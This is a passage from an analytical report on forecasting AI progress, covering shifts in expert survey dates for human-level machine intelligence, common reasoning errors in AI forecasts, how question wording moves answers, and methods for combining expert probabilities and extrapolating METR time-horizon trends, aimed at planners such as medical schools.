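The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. If researchers had always answered "about twenty years", the 2016 survey would have given a date around 2036. Their latest answer falls in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular, but the researchers reached it by cutting their estimate of the time remaining by more than half.

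For a medical school the difference is large. A student who started in 2022 at the age of 18 will be 55 in 2059 and 38 in 2042. Someone who had planned her training around the 2022 survey would have learned in 2026, when the latest results came out, that researchers had come to expect HLMI in the middle of her career instead of near its end. Sampling error measures only how far an answer might change if the survey had reached different researchers at the same moment, so it doesn't cover the larger risk that researchers will change their minds.

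Small changes in the forecast date mean much less than large ones. Respondents give several combinations of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps involve judgment. The 2022 date also varies slightly between publications. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, describes its date of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous one, which implies 2060. The two-year change between 2016 and 2022 could therefore easily result from the method. A change of 12 years is harder to explain that way, but wording can move the date much further. When the December 2024 survey asked about automating all occupations, the date was 2098.

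Dates have also varied between surveys that used other definitions. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Six or seven years later, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040. A planner could therefore have got very different dates depending on which survey she read. The difference doesn't show that experts had changed their minds, because the second survey set an easier standard and many of its respondents had come to conferences on AGI.

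The history gives little support for assuming that the next survey will give an even earlier date because recent ones have. Good moved his date later as he learned more, and expert opinion as a whole seems to have done the same after the disappointments of the 1970s. Four surveys are too few to establish a trend, and most of the movement in them happened in one year. If researchers had good reason to expect that they would soon give an earlier date, they should have given it already.

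The movement also doesn't show that the newer dates are more accurate. Researchers in 2024 had seen systems that those in 2016 had not, which is a good reason to prefer their answer, but people also overreact to impressive demonstrations. Only about 10% of the people invited to the latest survey replied, and its authors think it probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it drew on. The responses were also more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026.

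Very little of these forecasts can be tested yet. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would do most jobs as well as people by 2022. Machines did not, but anyone who gave it a 10% chance should have expected that, so the result is almost no evidence about whether 2040 is right. The 2023 survey put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%. If that year passes without it, the researchers' date of 2047 will be almost as uncertain as before.

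## The most common errors and how to spot them

The founders of AI expected far too much of computers, and the biologists who forecast scores on the virology test expected too little. Psychologists and AI researchers have described reasoning errors that could explain both mistakes, and a planner can often spot them long before the forecast can be checked. The table gives typical wording for each error and a question that helps expose it. The wording is only a clue, because a forecast that uses it can still be right.

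| Error | Typical wording | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Judging what is hard for machines by what is hard for people | "It can't even count letters, so it will never read a scan" | How does software score on this task itself? |
| Judging by the last tool used | "I tried it and it was useless" | Which version was that, and when? |
| Underestimating compound growth | "At this rate it will take decades" | How long did the last doubling take, and what would stop the next one? |
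| Assuming a task needs human understanding | "You have to understand people to do this" | Which result would be worse if software got there another way? |
| Taking a first success for most of the journey | "The hard part is done" | Which steps are left, and has anyone managed one of them? |
| Expecting what one hopes for | "Other jobs, yes, but not mine", or "Our product will do this next year" | What would you say about a neighbouring profession, or what date did you give last time? |
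| Sliding from capability to adoption | "Once it can do this, we won't need radiologists" | Who has to approve it, pay for it and reorganise their work first? |
| Leaving terms vague | "It doesn't truly understand", or "It reads like a doctor" | Which test would show that? |
| Giving too narrow a range | "By 2035, definitely" | What could make it take half as long, or twice as long? |

### Judging what is hard for machines by what is hard for people

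People acquire skills in a fairly reliable order, so success at something hard is good evidence that a person can do easier things too. Anyone who can do long division, for example, can also count to ten. Machines acquire skills in a different order. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people struggle to do in their heads but computers could do in the 1950s. People can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph, but software didn't match them at this kind of task until the 2010s.

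The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in 1988. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his explanation that evolution has had about a billion years to refine perception and movement, so people do these things without noticing how complicated they are, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like hard work. Mitchell argues that AI researchers keep underestimating how complex everyday skills are because so much of our own thinking is unconscious.

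The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 may have made this mistake, since they forecast that AI would fold laundry 29 years before it won the Putnam mathematics competition. Judging by AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, laundry probably came first by only a couple of years, if at all.

One error is to treat Moravec's paradox as a rule that whatever is hard for people will be easy for machines. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested this rule, and that it appears to hold only because of which tasks AI researchers discuss. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving those out makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites. The rule can also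 give false comfort. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of what machines couldn't do until deep learning made it much easier around 2012, so a nurse shouldn't assume that her job is safe for decades because robots are clumsy today.

Erdil's more modest claim, that how hard a problem is for people is at best a weak guide to how hard it is for machines, has some experimental support. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 mathematics problems from an international school test. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but its success on a problem had no detectable relationship with how many people could solve it. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 others to predict a person's. Those predicting ChatGPT's performance still expected it to do worse on the problems that people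 find harder, though the effect was about half as strong as in predictions about a person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, which is a sensible way to judge a student but misled them about ChatGPT.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a wider range of tasks. They showed people how an LLM had answered one question and asked whether this changed their view of how it would answer another. From 18,972 such judgements on 79 kinds of task, the researchers built a model of how people generalise. It predicted that people would change their minds 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after seeing a right one. So a doctor may revise her opinion of an LLM more readily after seeing it make one mistake than after seeing it get something right.

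Vafa and colleagues compared what people would expect of eight LLMs with how the LLMs performed. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best when a mistake was no worse than a missed opportunity, and worst when the user wanted to be 99% sure of a right answer before relying on the LLM. People who had seen GPT-4 answer well tended to trust it on questions it got wrong. GPT-4's last place for the cautious user is a fragile result, because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers estimated people's beliefs with a statistical model. But it is a plausible warning for medicine, where mistakes are serious and a fluent answer about one disease can make a doctor trust the next answer too much.

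More experience doesn't necessarily correct these expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they don't. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose between a person and an AI system 60 times and showed them the result each time. The best policy was to use the AI only for the problems people found hard. When the researchers gave the AI a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when they presented it as a "black box". The groups had fewer than 60 people each, but the result suggests that a planner should show experts a system's scores on separate tasks before letting them chat with it.

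### Judging by the last tool used, and missing compound growth

A doctor often bases her opinion of AI on a few sessions with whatever software she happened to try, and she may not revise it when the software changes. Dreyfuss and Raux found one reason for this in an experiment where they showed parents and expectant parents useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. One group saw answers that at least concerned the right subject, while the other saw equally useless answers that a person would find bizarre. When participants were offered a link to either the chatbot or some articles, 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. Most of the chatbot's answers to other questions were very helpful. Someone who gives up on a tool after a bizarre mistake won't find out that the mistake was unusual, or that a later version no longer makes it.

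Even someone with up-to-date information can wrongly assume that software will improve by the same amount each year. If its ability doubles at regular intervals, the yearly gains keep growing. The tendency to treat such growth as a straight line is called exponential growth bias. Suppose software can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, up from half an hour six months ago. The table shows the longest task it will be able to complete under three assumptions.

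| Years from now | Gains half an hour every six months | Doubles every year | Doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 3 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| 5 | 6 hours | 32 hours | 1,024 hours |

After five years, the straight line gives less than a day's work, while doubling every six months gives about half a year of full-time work. But a forecaster who knows that growth is exponential also needs the right doubling time, as the middle column shows. If it turns out to be a year instead of six months, the five-year forecast is 32 times too high.

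Experiments in many settings have found that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 guessed how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites evidence that people with an advanced education in mathematics make the same mistake, so a doctor's training in statistics may not prevent it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found that people's estimates were much more accurate when a chart used a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the value and steady doubling looks like a straight line.

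In two experiments with several hundred Americans, Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner studied exponential growth bias in judgments about AI. They concluded that this bias leads people to underestimate AI, and that people resist the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves, according to the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. This is good evidence that people don't follow their own assumptions through. It can't show that they are wrong about AI, because the questions concerned a future decades away and progress may slow before then.

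Growth that is about to level off looks just like growth that will continue. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, argues that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular over long periods. This regularity is a reason to use the trend as a baseline for the next few years, but a much weaker reason to expect ten more doublings, since each one requires finding the money, the data or the ideas.

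### Assuming a task needs human understanding because people use it there

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. A driver, for example, can't list the rules she uses to judge whether a cyclist is about to swerve. The economist David Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox, and it explains why programmers struggled to automate many ordinary skills. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving in traffic as an example of work that would be very hard to automate, because nobody could write down everything a driver does. Yet Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, was testing cars on public roads by about 2010. Narayanan now considers self-driving cars much safer than human drivers.

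Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write the rules, but it is a mistake to conclude that software can't do the task, because software can learn from examples. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) warns against this kind of argument, even though it is extremely sceptical about AI in the next two decades. To prove that a technology won't arrive, one has to rule out every possible design, including those nobody has thought of yet. An expert who has watched every attempt fail for decades has ruled out only those attempts. The paper also points out that optimists have wrongly predicted self-driving cars since 1958.

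Software and equipment can do some medical tasks without understanding the patient. Some British GPs thought a doctor was needed to collect information from patients, but Blease and colleagues cite a ten-year study in which blood pressure readings were more accurate when taken outside the clinic than in a doctor's office, partly because the doctor's presence affects some patients' blood pressure. Taking a history of vague symptoms is much harder, but the example shows why a planner should ask what a task has to achieve before asking how a doctor does it.

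Empathy is the hardest case. Some GPs argued that a doctor's attention is itself part of the treatment. If they are right, a more capable program wouldn't provide that benefit, because it depends on who gives the attention. The objection can become a useful forecast if the GP says which result would be worse. For example, a GP might predict that lonely patients would stop taking their tablets if a machine looked after them.

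### Taking a first success for most of the journey

The opposite error is to believe that any improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a single path to human-level AI. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She also lists systems that people hailed as first steps, including the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's question-answering system Watson.

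The fallacy is persuasive because the remaining work is hard to see. A demonstration shows what the software can do under conditions its developers have chosen, and people take the other skills the task requires for granted because they use them without thinking. *Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) covers a related error, the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take. Self-driving cars are a good example of both. Mitchell collects forecasts for 2020, none of which came true. Business Insider claimed in 2016 that there would be 10 million self-driving cars on the road, and Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million within a year.

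Even cautious people have made this mistake. Claude Shannon's 1963 forecast about simulated nerve cells looks very good today, but Mitchell quotes him as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected laboratories to produce something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Someone who remembers only one of these forecasts will misjudge how good he was at forecasting.

Critics can also be too quick to call a claim an example of this fallacy. Mitchell's examples include a description of GPT-3, an LLM released in 2020, as a step towards general intelligence. That description looks more reasonable now that later LLMs have beaten doctors in tests based on written emergency records. Progress on a narrow task is worth extrapolating when there are several results over time, rather than one impressive demonstration, and the test resembles the task the planner cares about.

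Narayanan suggests another way to judge whether AI's success at one task will carry over to others. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately and accurately who won, but software can't write millions of legal arguments and get equally reliable feedback on each. On this view, software should improve faster at medical tasks with a clear answer, such as predicting whether a biopsy will confirm a tumour, than at telling a family that treatment has failed. This rule of thumb is plausible but hasn't been tested much, and developers may find other ways to give software feedback.

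### Expecting what one hopes for

People may expect AI to transform work in general but make an exception for their own job. The reason could be self-interest, or that people know their own job in detail and others only in outline, so other jobs look simpler than they are. The evidence that doctors do this is thin, because none of the medical surveys asked the same doctors about both their own work and another profession's. The closest is the Irish survey, in which students heading for general practice or internal medicine expected less change in GPs' work than other students did.

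The British GPs' answers suggest a milder version of this error. They mostly expected software to take over their paperwork and leave them the parts of the job they valued. One wanted the technology soon, in order to "get back to proper diagnosing and doctoring", according to Blease and colleagues. It would suit GPs if software developed in this order, which is a reason to check their forecasts carefully but isn't evidence that the forecasts are wrong.

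Outsiders can make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much of a job AI will take over. Blease and colleagues quote a forecast from medical AI research that algorithms would take over much of the work of radiologists and pathologists in "years, not decades". Radiologists who doubted such forecasts had a personal interest in the answer, but they also knew what else their job involved. In METR's first trial, software developers predicted a smaller speedup from AI in their own work than AI specialists and economists did, and the developers came closer to the truth. When someone exempts her own job, it is better for a planner to ask her which task the outsiders have left out than to dismiss her. The planner can then ask whether a neighbouring profession could give the same answer.

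AI developers have strong incentives to be optimistic, because forecasts of rapid progress attract investors, customers and good staff. Mitchell describes a cycle in which apparent breakthroughs lead to confident predictions and funding from governments and companies, then progress stalls and the funding disappears. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned of such a collapse in 1984, and it happened about five years later. Some sceptics have a financial interest too, because they sell books and talks about how AI is overrated. Meikle thinks that many people reject the idea of superior machines simply because they don't want to live with them.

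Discounting every forecast from people with a stake in AI would also be a mistake. Most of Murphy and colleagues' panel expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did, and several of the panel's forecasts of test scores have turned out too low. The accuracy of a forecaster's past predictions is a better guide than her motives. If a company has promised a product "next year" three years in a row without delivering it, a planner has good reason to ignore the fourth promise.

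### Loose words and narrow ranges

Forecasters often treat a prediction about what software can do as a prediction about jobs, as Geoffrey Hinton did with radiology. Narayanan points out that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, because the supporting infrastructure wasn't there. He concludes that society doesn't need to predict breakthroughs, since slow adoption leaves time to react. This is less reassuring for a medical school, which trains people for careers of about 40 years. Adoption also isn't always slow. AI companies' revenue in 2025 grew much faster than most forecasters expected, perhaps because people could use the software on computers and phones they already owned.

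A doctor who never sees AI used in their hospital can't conclude that it doesn't work. The hospital may have turned down a program that works because nobody would pay for it or accept legal responsibility for it.

Vague terms make this confusion easier. In 1976 McDermott complained about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince themselves. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks. When software beat people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", newspapers reported that computers were better at reading. But the tests covered only a narrow part of reading, and software could sometimes do well on them by using statistical shortcuts. A benchmark called "diagnosis" that consists of written cases can mislead readers in the same way.

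Sceptics also benefit from vague terms. People once regarded playing chess and recognising speech as signs of intelligence, but many stopped doing so once computers could do them, a habit known as the AI effect. A doctor who says that software will never "really" understand patients can redefine "understand" after each success. McDermott's remedy of replacing the word with a description of what the software would have to do would help here too.

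Giving too narrow a range is the easiest error to recognise, and probably the hardest to correct. Experts usually have one story in mind about how a technology will develop, and find it hard to imagine others in as much detail. Armstrong and colleagues studied famous AI predictions and concluded that all kinds of predictions need greater uncertainty. The case for wider ranges is stronger for longer-term forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review by Fye and coworkers in which 38% to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-term ones did.

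The example of task lengths shows how quickly uncertainty builds up. Going from one-hour tasks to 1,024-hour tasks takes ten doublings, which means five years if each takes six months and ten years if each takes a year. A forecaster who isn't sure which rate is right should give a range at least five years wide, even before she allows for progress slowing down or for long tasks differing from short ones in some way that matters.

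### Which errors are commonest

No study seems to have counted how often each of these errors occurs in a fair sample of AI forecasts. In a related study, *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) compared experts' expectations for medical devices with what had happened five years later. They found that the experts had expected some devices to succeed that didn't, and had missed others that did. They traced these errors to experts' difficulty in thinking abstractly about what a device is for. *Why Most Tech Predictions Fail in the Same 4 Ways* gives a count, but it is one person's self-published audit of 214 predictions. Its claim that every failure had one of four causes suggests that the categories were very flexible.

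The table counts 22 forecasts discussed above that clearly missed or look very likely to have missed, counting each forecaster or group once per subject. These are selected cases, so the table can't show how common the errors are in general.

| Most likely error | Expected too much | Expected too little |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a first success for most of the journey | 7: Simon on chess, Simon on all human work, Good, Minsky, Shannon, Schwartz, self-driving cars by 2020 | 0 |
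| Outdated impressions or missed compound growth | 0 | 7: virology test, 2022 tournament, Murphy's panel on mathematics and programming, Manifold traders, AI Digest respondents on cybersecurity, 2016 researchers on language and code, AI companies' revenue |
| Sliding from capability to help in practice or jobs | 3: developers' trial, laboratory trial, Hinton on radiologists | 0 |
| Judging by what is hard for people | 1: 2016 researchers on laundry and video games | 1: 2016 researchers on the Putnam competition |
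| No obvious error | 3: 1972 poll, GPs who expected replacement within four years, AI Digest respondents on fixing software | 0 |

The top two errors account for 14 of the 22 cases, but choosing an error for each case involved a lot of guesswork. Nobody can know why Minsky was too optimistic, and several errors may have contributed to one forecast. The method is also partly circular, since a forecast that came true early was always more likely to be classed as missed growth. The table omits vagueness, because a vague forecast can't clearly fail, and own-job exemption, because the sceptical doctors' forecasts haven't been settled. Both could be more common than any error in the table.

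We can also use the tally to roughly test Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Exponential growth bias could explain this pattern. In the coronavirus experiment, people guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, because a straight line drawn through an exponential curve lies above it at first and below it later.

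Amara's law is that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Of the 22 forecasts, 15 looked ten years ahead or less. Only five of those were about effects, meaning practical help, jobs or adoption, and four of the five were overestimates, as the law predicts. All 15 together included eight overestimates and seven underestimates, but most of the underestimates were about test scores. Of the seven forecasts that looked further ahead, six were overestimates, which is the opposite of what the law predicts.

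The second half of Amara's law, that people underestimate a technology's effects in the long run, is harder to test. People who expected little of AI in the long run seldom gave dates, so their mistakes rarely appear in a tally like this one. Self-driving cars fit both halves of the law, since the promises for 2020 came too early and the doubters of 2004 underestimated what software would eventually do. Amara's law is therefore a reasonable warning about promises for the next few years, but not a good reason to raise a forecast for the 2040s.

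## Questioning experts and combining their answers

The wording of a question can change an expert's AI forecast more than a year of rapid progress does. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) became 13 years earlier. Within the 2023 survey, two ways of asking about HLMI produced dates 17 years apart, and asking about occupations instead of tasks produced a date 69 years later. A planner who hears a date from a doctor therefore needs to know what question the doctor was answering.

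### How wording moves the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that every timing question in the 2023 survey had two versions. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years for each. The other half received three numbers of years and supplied the probabilities. An even chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight because the researchers don't know which version is more accurate.

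The effect is just as large for a medical job. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts asked some researchers in how many years there would be a 90% chance that machines could do a surgeon's work better and more cheaply than a surgeon. Their median answer was 50 years. It asked others how likely this was within 50 years, and their median answer was 50%.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. "Full automation of labour" means that machines can do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whereas HLMI covers every task. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, but researchers have repeatedly put it decades later.

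| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's account of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The gap is narrowing, but it is still longer than a doctor's career.

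Nobody knows why the gap exists. Before the 2023 survey asked about all occupations, it asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then about a job that the respondent expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases first may have made people more cautious. Some may also have pictured companies replacing their staff, although the question told them to think about feasibility. And only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

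These surveys showed each person only one version of a question, but a planner interviewing a doctor can ask both for the year by which something will probably happen and for the probability that it happens by a given year. Suppose a GP says there is a 50% chance that software will match her by 2040, and a few minutes later gives it a 20% chance by 2045. The planner can show her the contradiction and ask which answer she would bet on. This will produce a single forecast, though it may not be more accurate.

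Answers to a well-worded question can still be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel what share of panellists would say that AI progress by 2030 had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. FRI first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected it after criticism, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow would also have answered 23% if she expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid".

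### Who should answer which part

The track records of the different kinds of expert suggest splitting the question among them. Doctors would define the task, set the pass mark and describe the consequences of a failure. AI specialists would report what current systems can do and how fast they are improving. Superforecasters would then estimate the probabilities.

Doctors have a bigger role than it seems, because deciding whether an AI system matches a GP takes medical judgement. AMIE's first seven suggestions included the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, but its top suggestion was right for only 56%, so the answer depends on which figure counts. A GP might welcome seven suggestions from a colleague, but not from a system that sends patients home before they have seen a doctor. She might also point out that missing one case of meningitis is worse than mislabelling fifty colds, so an overall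 percentage is a poor pass mark on its own.

AI specialists get the second part because their modest advantage is in forecasting test scores over the next year or so. They can also warn a planner that a system's training data may have included the test questions, or that a company has reported only its best result.

Superforecasters are practised at stating probabilities and starting from past cases, but this is a weaker reason to trust them on AI than on politics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he argued in 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030,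 and anyone who expected fast progress will look more accurate when judged on a period of fast progress. But his result agrees with that of the 2022 tournament, although superforecasters seemed to have closed much of the gap with the experts by spring 2026.

It would be sensible to have superforecasters read the specialists' evidence before answering, and to collect the specialists' own probabilities too. If the two groups disagree, the planner should see both figures.

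Nobody seems to have tested this division of labour as a whole. Researchers could do so by giving the same questions to two sets of panels, one that splits the work and one in which everyone answers everything, and comparing their scores. Existing panels are a useful starting point. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public about METR's time horizon (the length of software task that AI can complete), all three groups forecast the same published number, but none had a separate job.

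Experts will disagree even within well-chosen professions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that LLMs drafted and researchers checked, people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A planner therefore needs several people from each profession, and they should answer separately before they talk to each other.

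A Delphi survey lets participants exchange reasons without the most senior doctor deciding the answer. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a recent one, in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the 24 probabilities into one overall figure, because the categories overlap.

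Suppose a medical school's panel gives software a 50% chance of matching GPs by 2035 at each of three tasks: diagnosis, referral and treatment plans. The chance that it matches them at all three could be anything from 0% to 50%. Multiplying the three figures gives 12.5%, but that assumes the tasks are independent, and one better model would probably help with all of them. If the school needs the chance of all three, it should ask the panel for that directly.

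### Combining probabilities

The simplest ways to combine several people's probabilities are to take the mean or the median. Both are defensible, and in the 2022 tournament the median was much more accurate than most individuals. Dates are harder to combine. When people were asked in 2023 how many years it would take to reach an even chance of full automation of labour, the answers listed by Adamczewski had a median of 70 years but a mean of about 784,000, because a few people had typed enormous numbers.

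A less obvious weakness of the mean is that it barely changes when one forecaster makes a small probability much smaller. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, she thinks the event ten times less likely, but the mean falls only to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability to odds (10% becomes 1 to 9), multiply the $n$ odds together, take the $n$th root and convert the result back to a probability. This gives 3.2% when the second forecaster says 1%, and 1.0% when she says 0.1%.

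That method doesn't discount extreme answers, which is a mistake if the people who give them are overconfident. One answer of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, whatever everyone else thinks. Adamczewski couldn't use the method on the 2023 survey because too many respondents' fitted probabilities were practically 0 or 1. He used the median instead, though he had very low confidence that it was better than the mean.

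Adamczewski's other choices changed the forecast dates substantially. The published HLMI forecast gives a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. He merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations and took the median, which gave 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Depending on the analysis, the date for an even chance of full automation falls near the middle of a new medical student's career or after her retirement. He recommends reporting the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single year, and showing how much respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents gave chances of automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

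Sometimes no average is informative. When asked for the probability of automating all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave answers close to 0% and many others gave answers close to 100%. A combined forecast of 50% would represent almost none of their views. A planner who finds a split like this should report both views and find out what the two groups disagree about.

### Giving more weight to experts who have scored well

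A median gives equal weight to a careful forecaster and a careless one. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed an alternative, the classical model, in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts first answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. The analyst then weights their real forecasts by how well they did on the test.

For each test question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should therefore fall below her low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above her high values. The calibration score measures how far the results depart from that pattern:

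$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}, \qquad C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2ND\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the expected share of true answers in each of the four intervals, $s_i$ is the actual share, and $N$ is the number of questions. An empty interval adds nothing to $D$, which is zero when the actual shares match the expected ones. $C$ uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to estimate how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. It ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

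An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The information score for a question is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the share of the plausible range that each interval covers. The analyst averages $I$ over the questions, multiplies it by $C$ and rescales the results so that the experts' weights add up to 100%.

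In this invented example, three doctors answer ten questions about how often software got something right. The true answers are 15%, 30%, 40%, 47%, 48%, 52%, 53%, 60%, 70% and 75%. To keep the arithmetic short, each doctor repeats the same three values for all ten questions, and the plausible range is 0% to 100%.

| Doctor | Low, middle, high | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
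|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 87% |
| B | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 2% |
| C | 10, 50, 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 11% |

B's ranges are the most informative, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them, so B gets almost no weight. C is well calibrated, but C's ranges give little information. Suppose the doctors then estimate the chance that software will match GPs at diagnosis by 2033, and A says 40%, B 90% and C 50%. The weighted forecast is 42%, the median is 50% and the plain mean is 60%.

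The weights depend heavily on luck when there are only ten test questions. If one true answer had been 15% instead of 60%, A's calibration score would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.30. A median needs no test questions, and one extreme answer can't move it far. With three doctors and ten questions, it would be hard to argue that 42% is a better estimate than 50%.

The bigger difficulty is finding test questions that resemble the real one. Volcanologists can test each other on past eruptions. For forecasts about next year's software, a planner could ask about results from recent studies that the doctors haven't read, such as the share of patients for whom AMIE's first suggestion was right. No comparable questions exist for forecasts about 2043. Good scores on short-range questions may not identify the better long-range forecasters either, because Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by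 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the events of 2025 about equally well. Cooke's model is worth trying for short-range forecasts once a panel has answered a few dozen questions, but the median is safer for long-range ones.

### How far a trend can carry a forecast

AI specialists can often give a planner a trend as well as an opinion. The best-known trend is the growth in METR's time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023. Before 2024 it grew about threefold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, doubling every seven or eight months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow at each rate.

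| Time from now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times | 6 |
| 5 years | 33,000 times | 380 times | 86 |
| 20 years | 1.2 billion billion times | 21 billion times | 55 million |

The disagreement is tolerable in a two-year forecast. Over twenty years, though, even the slower rate turns a one-hour task into one that would take a person 2.4 million years without a break. A medical school can't use a figure like that, even if the doubling time is measured more precisely.

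The doubling time is uncertain. METR's older set of tasks gave 165 days for the same period, and the estimate fell to 131 days when METR added new tasks and changed its testing software. Over two years, a doubling time of 165 days implies 21-fold growth, and 131 days implies 48-fold. So a change in how METR measures AI can more than double a two-year forecast, even if AI develops no differently.

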